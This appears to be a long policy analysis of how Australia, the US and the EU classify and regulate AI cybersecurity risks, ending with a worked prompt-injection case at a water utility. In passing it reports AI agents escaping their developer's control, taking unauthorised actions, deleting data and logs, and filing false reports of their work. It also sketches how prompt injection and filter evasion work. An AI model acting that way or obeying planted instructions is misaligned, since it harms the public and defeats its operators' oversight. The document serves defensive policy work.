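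The concern seems to extend beyond AI specialists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 100 national security practitioners. More than half put the risk of a potential catastrophe from loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. This result compares each person's estimate with their own threshold, so it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who expects a 2% risk but accepts only 1% would be in that group, while someone who expects 15% and accepts 20% would not.

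### Who the experts were

The 64 experts in the stress test came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The announcement gives no details of how the researchers chose them. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. If the sample were random, the margin of error would put the 18% who thought loss of control was likely to cause harm in a range from about 10% to 29%, but that range does not account for bias in the choice of experts.

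Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and the announcement used the survey to argue for one. The answers may still be accurate, but having someone without a stake in the result ask the same questions would be a useful check. That check matters most for the finding that current measures are inadequate, because it is a judgment about policy and directly supports the charity's recommendations. The Strategist reports that the method and scenarios are available to regulators and security agencies, so the government could repeat the survey with its own panel.

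Saeri and colleagues describe their recruitment in much more detail. They used direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. In the two channels where they could track responses, 163 of 826 people (about 20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who nominated themselves may be more worried than other experts, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

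The Delphi study does not provide fully independent support for the stress test. Greg Sadler, the lead author of the stress test, also co-authored the Delphi study, as did Tkeshelashvili, and Alexander Saeri contributed to the stress test. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it makes the three surveys weaker evidence than three by unconnected groups would be.

### Overlapping categories and the faults of risk matrices

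Survey categories can overlap. If a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the attack falls under both open-weight misuse and access to dangerous capabilities. A planner who added the expected losses for the two categories would count the hospital's loss twice. The Delphi study's categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of its highest-rated categories for catastrophe.

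Risk matrices also create problems because they replace numbers with broad bands. On the UK scale, a 5% chance of 41 deaths and a 25% chance of 200 deaths can fall in the same cell, although the expected number of deaths is about two in the first case and 50 in the second.

A matrix can reverse the order of two risks. A 26% chance of 41 deaths scores 5 × 3 = 15, while a 24% chance of 200 deaths scores 4 × 3 = 12. But the lower-scoring risk has more than four times as many expected deaths (48 compared with 10.7).

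The top likelihood band starts at 25% because the British register deals mostly with unlikely events. This makes the band too broad to distinguish most of the AI threats. The stress test's experts rated four of the five at least a "realistic probability", which means 40–50% on the UK's scale. All four therefore get the same likelihood score, even though the experts considered agent errors clearly more likely than dangerous capabilities.

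The impact bands also combine deaths and money inconsistently. In the stress test, the moderate band starts at nine deaths or A$20 million, which is about A$2.2 million per death. The catastrophic band starts at 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion, which is A$20 million per death. An expert who thinks mainly about money may therefore choose a different band from one who thinks mainly about deaths, even if they expect the same event.

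Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, outside experts challenge the scores, and officials rate their confidence in each one and draw lines on the chart to show the uncertainty. These precautions make doubtful scores easier to recognise, but they do not correct the distortions the bands cause.

Relying on a single scenario can also mislead planners. Before 2023, the UK register based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, and the government has since added more varied scenarios in response to COVID-19. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method for the Cabinet Office, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. For loss of control, one scenario might involve an agent that escapes briefly and exposes patient records, and another might involve an agent that keeps returning to a power company's network. The two would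 need different plans and scores.

### Ranking risks without frequency data

The best reply to these criticisms is that governments have to set priorities anyway. A ministry that refuses to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it, and even spending nothing implies an estimate. The UK plans for attacks even without a long record of successful ones, by judging the attackers' intent and abilities and the weaknesses of their targets. Much the same approach could work for criminals who use AI.

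A rough estimate may be enough if the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. Suppose a measure costs A$100 million and would prevent one in ten losses of control that would otherwise cost A$20 billion each. The measure would be worth its cost if the chance of a loss of control were above 5%. A planner could decide without knowing whether the chance was 10% or 20%, but would need to know whether it was 1% or 10%, and experts disagree about that.

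Governments can also rely less on these estimates by preparing for consequences that many risks share. The UK government prepares this way for disruption to essential services, whatever the cause. Governments can justify backups, for example, without an accurate probability for each threat. The case for measures against a single threat, such as monitoring what frontier models do inside AI companies, depends more on the estimate for that threat.

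Expert surveys are therefore better for choosing which risks to investigate than for dividing a budget. The stress test gives a good reason to examine loss of control, even though few respondents considered it likely, but it does not show that the government should spend 46 times as much on that risk as on agent errors.

### How the events of 2026 affect the estimates

Both expert panels gave their answers before the main incidents of 2026. Of these, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July is the most relevant to loss of control. It meets Good Ancestors' definition of the term, but it is not known to have caused nine deaths or A$20 million in damage in Australia. It is evidence that one step towards such harm is easier than many had assumed.

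How far the estimate should rise depends on how unlikely the escape would have been if no serious harm were coming. Suppose an expert put the chance of harm at 15% before the escape, and thinks the escape was twice as likely if that harm will occur as if it will not. The expert should then raise the estimate to about 26%. If the escape was equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 15%.

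Evidence of rising risk is clearer for dangerous capabilities. The FortiGate break-ins showed what an attacker of modest skill could do with AI, and GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded on AISI's hardest test network. The newly found weaknesses in cryptography mainly affect the estimate of severity, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's test results raise the estimated likelihood of open-weight misuse.

The gym booking and the false police tip show that agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary settings, but the harm in both cases was far below the survey's threshold. Studies of coding agents found that false reports were common but did not measure large losses from them. These findings are better evidence of how often agents fail than of how often a failure costs A$20 million.

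The lack of a confirmed large loss from an agent error in Australia is only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If the chance of such a loss over five years were 65% and the risk stayed constant, there would still be about a 76% chance of seeing none in the first 16 months (0.35^(16/60)). A company might also record a costly agent error as an ordinary software failure, which would leave it out of the count.

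## What governments have changed in their frameworks

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Australia changed the action plan for its cyber strategy, the government's security manual and the rules for critical infrastructure. The manual now has detailed controls for AI agents, and the infrastructure rules create a legal duty to manage risks from new technology, including AI. The action plan, which Good Ancestors had tried to influence, has much less about AI.

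### The Horizon 2 Action Plan

The government launched the plan on 11 June 2026. It is putting an extra A$89.3 million over four years into the strategy's second phase, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026). The plan has 19 actions, and its tables list 64 initiatives under them. Four of the 64 mention AI:

- The Department of Home Affairs will study AI threats with trusted partners and lead an AI working group under the Five Country Ministerial, a forum of ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.
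- It will assess whether existing crisis plans suit major AI incidents.
- It will try to learn more about AI incidents in critical infrastructure by sharing information with regulators and industry.
- The Australian AI Safety Institute will set out what the government expects of data centres and AI infrastructure developers.

The table compares the plan with the ten recommendations that Good Ancestors had made in August 2025.

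| Recommendation | What the action plan contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Launch an AI safety institute | A role for the institute, mainly on data centres |
| 2. Introduce an AI Act | Nothing |
| 3. Make AI procurement secure | Stronger security in all technology purchasing, with no checks specific to AI |
| 4. Plan separately for AI incidents | A review of existing crisis plans |
| 5. Intervene early in technology development | Secure-by-design standards for connected devices, not for AI models |
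| 6. Build an AI assurance industry | Support for cyber start-ups in general |
| 7. Strengthen global AI norms | The five-country working group |
| 8. Forecast AI progress and set triggers for action | No AI forecasts or triggers |
| 9. Update infrastructure protection for AI | More information on AI incidents, and possible reform of the SOCI Act |
| 10. Name AI security as a priority, with an "Essential Eight for AI" | AI appears among emerging technologies, with no list of minimum controls |

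The overlap doesn't show that the charity influenced the plan, which does not credit the submission for any of its measures.

Even the closest matches are weaker than what the charity asked for. The review of crisis plans has no published deadline and may lead to no changes. Information about AI incidents will be shared through existing forums, and the plan creates no duty to report incidents. The plan's summary promises that the AI Safety Institute will help Australia stay ahead of AI threats, but the only initiative assigned to the institute concerns investment in data centres.

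The plan also leaves out the charity's list of five threats. It describes criminals who use AI to work faster and organisations that fail to control access to their AI systems, but it does not mention agents that cause harm without an attacker.

That omission affects the plan's first objective, to turn workers into a "human firewall". Training can teach employees not to open suspicious emails, but it would not have stopped the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the assistant read an email its user had never opened.

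### The May advisory on frontier AI

In May 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies how to prepare for attackers with frontier models. It warned that such models make known flaws, old systems and careless habits more dangerous, creating a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes the advisory as saying that agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models". The advisory recommends applying the Essential Eight and the *Information Security Manual* instead. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gave agencies there the same assurance, in almost the same words, in *Cyber readiness in the frontier AI era*.

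It is unclear how binding the Australian advisory is. iTnews calls it mandatory, but the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025) describes advisories as guidance that helps agencies follow the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's own security rules. Those rules already require agencies to reach the second maturity level of the Essential Eight for patching and hardening applications, so the advisory mostly repeats an existing duty. The national auditor had found that some agencies were not meeting it.

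The advice is sound for an agency that runs ordinary commercial software, because its suppliers can use strong models to look for flaws and the agency installs the fixes. It is weaker for a benefits or tax system that an agency wrote itself, because no outside supplier is checking that code. An attacker with a strong model might find a flaw before the agency does.

The advisory does not ban AI from cyber defence. In its companion guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) accepts that AI can sort threats and speed up detection, but puts its adoption in the medium term, after agencies have dealt with insecure settings and outdated systems. ASD also warns that a poorly implemented AI tool could add to the risk.

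### AI controls in the security manual

The Australian Signals Directorate's manual has changed more than the strategy has. *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) lists 12 new controls on AI. Under these controls, organisations should have a policy on using general-purpose AI, verify where models and training data came from, and limit how many queries a model will answer. They should also hide a model's exact confidence scores, because attackers can use them to refine an input until it gets past a filter.

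The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) made boards or executive committees accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. Under another new control, staff who use their own devices for sensitive government data should not be able to give unapproved AI agents access to those devices.

According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the June 2026 edition increasingly treats AI as something organisations should use for defence, as well as something they must protect.

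The largest change for agents came in September. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists 44 new controls, seven of them specifically about AI agents. Three of the seven give each agent its own identity and place it in a register. The other four limit and record what agents do:

1. An agent gets only the tools, functions and permissions its purpose requires.
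2. When someone uses an agent, the agent can do only what both that person and the agent itself have permission to do.
3. Systems treat outside content, such as a web page or an email, as untrusted throughout, and prevent it from overriding instructions, permissions or approval requirements.
4. A central log records every tool the agent uses, every external request and every output.

ASD also tightened an older control that let organisations choose which risky actions an AI application should flag for approval. The control now calls for human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action, although someone still has to decide which actions qualify.

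The second control is the standard fix for the confused deputy problem. If applied strictly, it would stop an ordinary employee from asking an agent to install a patch, so some organisations will probably want exceptions.

Current models cannot fully meet the third control, because no known method guarantees that a model will always put its operator's instructions first. Software outside the model can enforce permissions and approvals regardless of what an email contains.

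Some of the most useful additions don't mention AI, such as recommendations to keep backups that nobody can alter or delete during a set period and to use separate logins for backup systems. With these protections, an AI agent that wiped a live database could not use the same access to wipe the backup, whether it acted by mistake, on its own initiative or on an attacker's instructions.

ASD presents all these controls as recommendations. The changes from December, March and September include no recommendation that organisations test whether they can shut an agent down, or that they check an agent's report of its work against the log. The missing shutdown test matters most for loss of control, and the missing log check for agent errors.

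### Binding rules for critical infrastructure

Australia's enhanced infrastructure rules took effect on 10 June 2026, the day before the government launched the action plan. They cover nine types of asset, including electricity, gas, water, liquid fuel and broadcasting, according to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*. Owners must manage the risk that "advanced, novel and emerging technology" is deployed in a way that could harm the asset, and the risk that it is used against the asset. Gliddon (2026) reports in *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* that this technology includes AI.

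Existing assets have until 10 June 2027 to meet these two requirements. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, owners must reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a corporation that fails to maintain or follow its risk programme can generally face a penalty of up to A$330,000. This maximum is about a sixtieth of the Good Ancestors survey's A$20 million economic threshold for "moderate" harm.

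The first requirement fits agent errors, unauthorised actions and prompt injection, because all three can follow from an owner's decision to deploy an agent. The second fits criminals who attack with AI. An agent that has escaped from a foreign laboratory does not clearly fit either, because the owner did not deploy it and it is debatable whether anyone is "using" it against the asset. A regulator could read the second requirement broadly, but its wording suggests a human attacker.

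During the government's consultation on the rules, Good Ancestors had asked for two further changes in *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in February 2026. It wanted specific guidance, without which it argued owners would not know what managing AI risk meant, and it wanted the enhanced rules to cover data centres. In the submission's scenario, a foreign group rents processors in a Sydney data centre and uses them to run a model that attacks Australian banks. ASD traces the attacks to the data centre, but the operator can't quickly tell which customer is responsible.

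The final rules leave data centres under the older, lighter requirements, but the Department of Home Affairs has indicated that it may extend the enhanced rules to more types of asset. The department began consulting on a second set of reforms to the SOCI Act on 3 July, according to Lander & Rogers' *SOCI Act 2026 reforms*. Corrs Chambers Westgarth expects these reforms to include a power to order infrastructure owners to stop using a particular product. The government could use such a power to stop them using an AI model it suspected of containing a backdoor.

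The rules also require owners to comply with a recognised security framework, such as the Essential Eight, by 10 June 2028. But iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that ASD expected to retire the Essential Eight at about that time. A water company that chose it could reach the legal deadline just as the framework was retired, although ASD says that work done under it will still be relevant under its successor.

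### The United States and the European Union

The US national cyber strategy of March 2026 presents AI agents mainly as a tool for defenders. It commits the government to adopting and promoting agentic AI to defend networks and disrupt attackers on a larger scale. Two months later, US agencies joined Australia and three other countries in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would seem to exclude defending a government network.

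NIST is adapting its existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI instead of writing a new one. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which explains what each of the framework's outcomes means in three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

For example, the framework already asks organisations to limit access permissions. Under Secure, that could mean restricting what a customer-service agent can read. Under Defend, it could mean letting a security agent isolate a laptop but not a whole hospital network. Under Thwart, it could mean removing unused accounts sooner, because an attacker's agent will find them faster.

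The profile's three areas apply to prompt injection, agents that make mistakes in security work, and AI-assisted attacks. None specifically addresses agents that exceed their operators' limits. US agencies published practices for these control incidents in October. The United States has therefore used both designs, extending its general framework for most AI risks and writing separate guidance for agents that exceed their limits. Both the profile and the practices are voluntary.

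The European Union has put binding duties on AI developers. Article 55 of its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A cybersecurity framework for water companies and hospitals could not easily impose these duties, because those organisations do not train the models.

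### One framework or a separate plan?

ASD and its partner agencies regard AI systems as IT systems and want organisations to secure them within existing cyber frameworks. Good Ancestors wants the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework to include a separate AI crisis plan. The plan would cover loss of control, widespread agent failures and compromised models, and set out how to contain a model, shut down agents, warn others who use the same system and work with foreign governments.

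The two positions overlap. Good Ancestors calls AI incidents "a special type of cyber incident" and wants the new plan to build on the existing cyber response plan. In its February submission, it asked for AI guidance within the ordinary infrastructure rules. ASD has considered giving AI agents a separate chapter in the successor to the Essential Eight. Chris Horlyck, a senior ASD official, told iTnews that agents' identities and prompt injection were different enough from conventional security problems to justify one. None of the successor's first three chapters is devoted to agents.

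The agencies' advice mostly covers everyday controls, while the charity's proposal covers who does what in a national emergency, so a government could accept both.

The existing framework is usually enough for agent errors. In one of Good Ancestors' examples, an AI system managing an electricity grid reports normal operations while it misses a series of failures. The grid operator needs independent alarms, good logs and a way to return to manual control. It would need the same things after a conventional software fault, so a national AI plan would add little.

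A separate plan becomes more useful if many operators rely on the same model and an update makes it fail for all of them at once. Investigators who treated the failures as a cyber attack could lose time looking for an intruder. They would need to find out who else used the model and whether its supplier could restore the previous version. ASD's new register would not give them this information, because its required entries cover an agent's owner, purpose, accounts and permissions but not the model it runs on. Adding the model and its version to the register would fix this without a separate framework.

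Prompt injection is the strongest argument for a single framework. In another of the charity's examples, an attacker manipulates an AI system that monitors drinking water so that it suppresses contamination alerts. The water company has to find the attacker, remove the planted text and check what else the attacker reached, which is ordinary work for a cyber response team. Sending the case to a separate AI team first would delay the response while people might be drinking contaminated water.

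Even so, the manual's existing controls were not enough by themselves, and it needed a new one for untrusted content. A single framework can cover prompt injection only if its maintainers keep adding controls specific to AI.

The charity's argument is strongest for loss of control. Cyber crisis plans are written for attacks by someone a government can identify, sanction or arrest. If an AI agent is acting outside its developer's control, officials instead need to know which company trained it, where copies might be running, and which cloud providers could cut off their computing power. Most of those companies will be abroad, and an Australian official who had to find the right contact at a foreign AI developer during the emergency would be starting too late.

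Victims may not know at first that they are dealing with an AI agent. Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers. If Australia had separate plans for cyber attacks and AI incidents, its agencies might have spent those days deciding which to use.

The better design is probably one crisis plan with extra steps for AI. The response to every intrusion would begin under the cyber plan, so that the victim could isolate its systems immediately. Officials would add the AI steps as soon as an AI agent was a plausible cause, without waiting for proof. A false alarm would mean a few unnecessary calls to AI developers and cloud companies, while a delay could give an agent time to copy itself or create new accounts.

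## Ways to organise a national list of AI risks

To judge whether an AI agent could have caused a failure, officials need a shared list of the ways AI does harm. A government can also use the list to assign each risk to an owner, choose controls, count incidents and compare risks. It can copy from many existing classifications; *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number at 74 or more.

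Those four uses suggest four tests for a list:

- Categories should not overlap. Suppose that in one year 60 incidents involve planted instructions, 40 involve an open-weight model, and 25 belong to both groups. Adding the two categories gives 100 incidents, but only 75 took place.
- The list should leave no gap, because an incident without a category has no owner and disappears from the statistics.
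- People should be able to recognise the category early. In the first hour, a duty engineer usually knows what has stopped working but not why.
- Each category should point to someone who can act.

For the last test, Saeri and colleagues usefully define responsibility by asking who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Their experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable. The people harmed by a failure are therefore often not the ones who should be responsible for managing the risk.

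The tests for a good list can conflict. A category called "other" leaves no gaps but doesn't show who is responsible for the risks in it. A list with only two entries, "attack" and "not an attack", has no overlaps or gaps, but investigators may need weeks to decide which one fits an incident. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that many classifications are meant to be complete but have overlapping categories, while others are short and leave risks out.

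### The logic of the Australian list

Good Ancestors defines two of its categories by asking whether the agent was competent and whether it pursued the goal its operator intended. Those two questions give four combinations:

| | Intended goal | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Competent agent | Normal operation | Unauthorised agent action |
| Incompetent agent | Agent error | No category |

The combination without a category can occur, for example if an agent tries to break into a competitor's database for its market research and crashes the database instead. The American definition of a control incident covers this case because it does not depend on the agent's skill.

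An agent's competence is still worth recording, because an agent can look safe simply by doing very little. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents doing office work, distinguishes a capability failure, in which the agent cannot operate its environment, from a safety failure, in which it can and produces something dangerous. One set-up cut the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.3 to 3.8%, but the agent also did less of its harmless work.

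"Normal operation" also implies that the operator's goal is lawful, which it is not when a criminal's agent attacks a hospital. Two further categories cover malicious users. They can overlap, because open-weight misuse is defined by the attacker's tool and access to dangerous capabilities by what the tool provides. A criminal who learns advanced hacking from a downloaded model fits both categories. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write thousands of ordinary scam emails fits only the first, and someone who learns advanced hacking from a hosted model fits only the second.

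Loss of control is an outcome that can follow from an unauthorised action or an attack. Novel vulnerabilities are weaknesses that exist before anything has gone wrong. There is a case for listing these vulnerabilities separately, because they call for unfamiliar controls. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples of how AI differs from ordinary software.

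The overlaps are therefore hard to remove by rewording the definitions. The six categories are based on several different features of an event, so one event can fit more than one category.

Good Ancestors links its list to the AI Risk Repository, a much longer classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Good Ancestors names seven of the repository's subdomains as relevant to cybersecurity, including cyberattacks, overreliance and multi-agent risks. It omits the subdomains for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and for AI that pursues its own goals, although these most closely match prompt injection and loss of control.

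The list's main strength is that it is short enough for a minister to remember, and one example is enough to explain each of its six categories. It is less helpful for assigning owners, because it does not pair each category with a responsible party. Good Ancestors does propose, as a general principle, that an Australian AI Act should allocate each risk to the party best placed to manage it. Under that proposal, developers could not use their terms of service to pass a risk to customers who have no practical way of controlling it.

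### Lists built on other principles

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance sort the risks of AI agents into five classes. Privilege risks come from excessive access or stolen identities. Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during set-up. Behaviour risks come from what the agent does. Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and data. Accountability risks are difficulties in finding out what happened and who was responsible.

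This arrangement is useful for choosing controls, because each class covers a part of the system that somebody can change. The agencies also state whether each group of recommended practices is mainly for developers, vendors or operators. But similar events can fall into different classes. The agencies put the procurement fraud under privilege and the patching agent that deletes firewall logs under behaviour, although in both cases an agent used its excessive permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them. Because the guidance is about securing agents, it has no class for criminals who use AI against ordinary systems.

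MIT's repository has a much wider scope. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified them by cause and by type of hazard or harm. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The classification by hazard or harm has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from discrimination to environmental damage. The frameworks they reviewed covered only eight subdomains on average, so comparing a national list with the repository is a good way to find gaps.

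Slattery and colleagues' scheme is less suitable for labelling incidents. About 21% of the risks with a causal classification were labelled "other" because their source was unclear or people and AI had produced them together. The harm domains overlap, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

Even the numbering can cause mistakes. In the March 2026 version of the paper, cyberattacks are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses these numbers. Good Ancestors uses the paper's numbers, so an official who looked up its "4.2" on the website would find the fraud category. A national register should store each category's name and version as well as its number.

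The EU's code of practice starts from the scale of harm. Its safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. METR's sample company policy under the code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), names four main risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, notes that the code lists the sources of risk, such as a model's offensive cyber abilities, separately from the types.

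The EU code assigns ownership most clearly, because it makes the model's provider responsible for every risk it lists. It can do this partly by leaving out everyone else, such as a water company that gives an AI agent too much access.

Technical lists sort risks by how an attack or failure works. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its ten entries and gives a named incident for six. The entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. Developers can readily turn such entries into tests and controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, for planning defences.

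OWASP's entries overlap too, since an attacker can hijack an agent's goal by poisoning its memory. The name of its tenth entry, "rogue agents", also has two meanings. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it for agents that act on their own initiative or conceal what they do, and give the Replit deletion as their example. Good Ancestors classifies that deletion as an unreliable action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "rogue agents" mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised. If a company reported a rogue agent to a national hotline, the person answering would not know whether to look for an intruder.

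OWASP's separate list for language model applications offers a rare check of such categories against recorded incidents. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The order comes mainly from a community vote, but for the first time OWASP also analyzed real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the vote and the incident data fully agreed on only one entry, disclosure of sensitive information. Prompt injection came first despite few recorded cases, as the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* indicates.

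The voters may have overestimated prompt injection, or people may record the damage they can see rather than its cause. If a planted email makes an assistant leak a contract, and the incident form allows only one label, the victim will probably choose "disclosure". The count for prompt injection then stays low however often it happens.

Classifying risks by root cause would avoid this problem, but it takes longer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses ten risk categories and assigns some tool-related harms by root cause instead of visible behaviour. An agent that escapes its sandbox might belong under misuse, prompt injection or tool misuse, depending on why it escaped. The paper also separates an agent that exploits a loophole in its goal from one that deceives its overseers in pursuit of a different goal. That distinction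 is useful to researchers, but an operator is unlikely to know which kind of agent they are dealing with on the day of the escape.

### A pump stops at two in the morning

Suppose a water utility's AI agent reads suppliers' notices, schedules repairs and has permission to stop pumps. A criminal uses an open-weight model to write a fake service notice from a pump manufacturer, and includes in it an instruction to stop pump 4 immediately.

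The agent reads the notice at 2:00 and stops the pump. Within ten minutes, 3,000 homes have lost water pressure. Staff restart the pump by hand at 6:00. Later that morning, they find the agent's command in the log, and the next day they find the planted text. Five months later, the police seize the criminal's computer and discover which model wrote the notice.

The table shows what an official could record using only the categories of each list.

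| List | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Australian list | Open-weight misuse, prompt injection, perhaps access to dangerous capabilities | The agent's broad permissions and the loss of water |
| Five Eyes guidance | Privilege and behaviour risks | The criminal's use of AI and the loss of water |
| MIT repository | An intentional cyberattack after deployment, and a security vulnerability | The open-weight model, the agent's permissions and the loss of water |
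| EU code | Cyber offence and a threat to public safety | The utility's agent and its permissions |
| OWASP agent list | Goal hijacking, tool misuse, perhaps privilege abuse | The criminal's use of AI and the loss of water |

At least two labels on the Australian list apply to the case. Under Good Ancestors' wording, it could also be an unauthorised action, because the agent competently pursued a goal its operator did not intend. A rule that excludes agents manipulated by an attacker removes that label. The case involved access to dangerous capabilities only if the criminal could not have written the notice alone, and the police may never find out whether that was true.

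MIT's question about who caused the harm is also hard to answer, because the criminal chose to attack but the agent issued the command. One careful official could record the cause as "human" and another as "other", and both answers would be defensible.

The EU code could apply to two companies, the provider of the model that wrote the notice and the provider of the model that ran the utility's agent. Each would have duties only if its model was capable enough to pose a systemic risk. According to BCLP, a provider must report within two days if its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The utility restarted its pump after four hours, so the two-day deadline probably would not apply. The developer of the open-weight model would be unlikely to know about the attack, since the criminal ran a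 private copy.

The engineer on duty at 2:10 could use very few of these categories. She knows that a pump has stopped and that homes have no water, but nobody has found the cause yet. Nearly every label in the table depends on the cause, apart from the EU's broad types of harm.

### Four fields instead of one category

A government could avoid many of these problems by recording four facts about each incident instead of choosing one category. The design described here is a new construction, which none of the organisations behind the existing lists has proposed. It has a field for each of the following:

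- the source, meaning the person or AI system that set the harm in motion, and any AI tool an attacker used
- the pathway, meaning the steps that led from the source to the harm
- the target, meaning the system affected
- the consequence, meaning what happened to people, services or data.

Existing work already uses parts of this idea. US guidance defines control incidents by their source and cybersecurity incidents by their target. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate a risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model can leak personal data because somebody entered the data earlier in the conversation, because the model memorised it during training, or because one customer's data reached another. Their auditors have tests for the first two mechanisms but not the third, and the classification shows that this test is missing.

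Bisconti and colleagues also label scenarios by the agent's failure, any high-risk setting under the EU's AI Act, and any matching systemic risk from the EU code. Attacks succeeded in 93.3% of the scenarios labelled "loss of control", but every scenario ran in a sealed workspace, and success meant that the agent had put a file into an unsafe state. The label referred to the kind of risk being tested, and no agent escaped. A national record also needs to keep possible consequences separate from actual ones.

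The record for the water utility would look like this:

| Field | Entry | When it becomes known | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 3,000 homes without normal water pressure for four hours | Begins at 2:10 | State emergency service |
| Target | Pump 4 | 2:10 | The water utility |
| Pathway | The agent obeyed a planted instruction and could stop a pump without approval | The next day | The agent's operator, here also the utility |
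| Source | A criminal using an open-weight model | Five months later | Police |

The engineer can fill in two fields within minutes, and the emergency service can start delivering water without knowing that AI was involved. Investigators fill in the other fields as they learn more. The early entries remain valid because investigators do not have to move the incident to a different category.

Owners will differ from case to case. In the gym booking, the gym would own the target because it could fix its booking system, while Andrew would own the pathway because he ran the agent. If an agent acts without instructions, the model's developer should own the source, because it can change the model.

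The Australian names could remain as labels within the fields. Agent error, unauthorised action and prompt injection belong under pathway, and open-weight misuse belongs under source. Loss of control belongs under consequence, and officials would add it if the operator could not stop the agent. Access to dangerous capabilities is harder to place, because it is rarely clear from a single incident how much capability the AI added.

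Separate fields also make counting easier. Officials could count the incidents that combined a planted instruction with an infrastructure target, without adding up overlapping categories. Some incidents have several steps in the pathway, so the agencies would need a rule, such as counting each incident by the first step inside the victim's systems. In the water case, that is the step where the agent follows the planted text.

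The same four fields can describe an event that has not happened. A planner could specify a source, pathway, target and consequence, then ask experts how likely the whole scenario is. The estimate would then refer to one defined level of harm. The Australian survey did not ensure this because it asked about likelihood and severity separately.

### What the extra fields cost

Four fields with six possible values each allow 1,296 combinations (6⁴), compared with six entries in the Australian list. No government could write a plan for every combination. Even with several hundred incidents a year, most combinations would have no cases, so officials would usually have to study one or two fields at a time.

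Officials are also more likely to disagree about some part of a record when it has more fields. If two officials agree on each field 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four fields only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But if they disagree only about the source, the other fields are still usable, whereas a wrong label in a single-category list affects the whole record.

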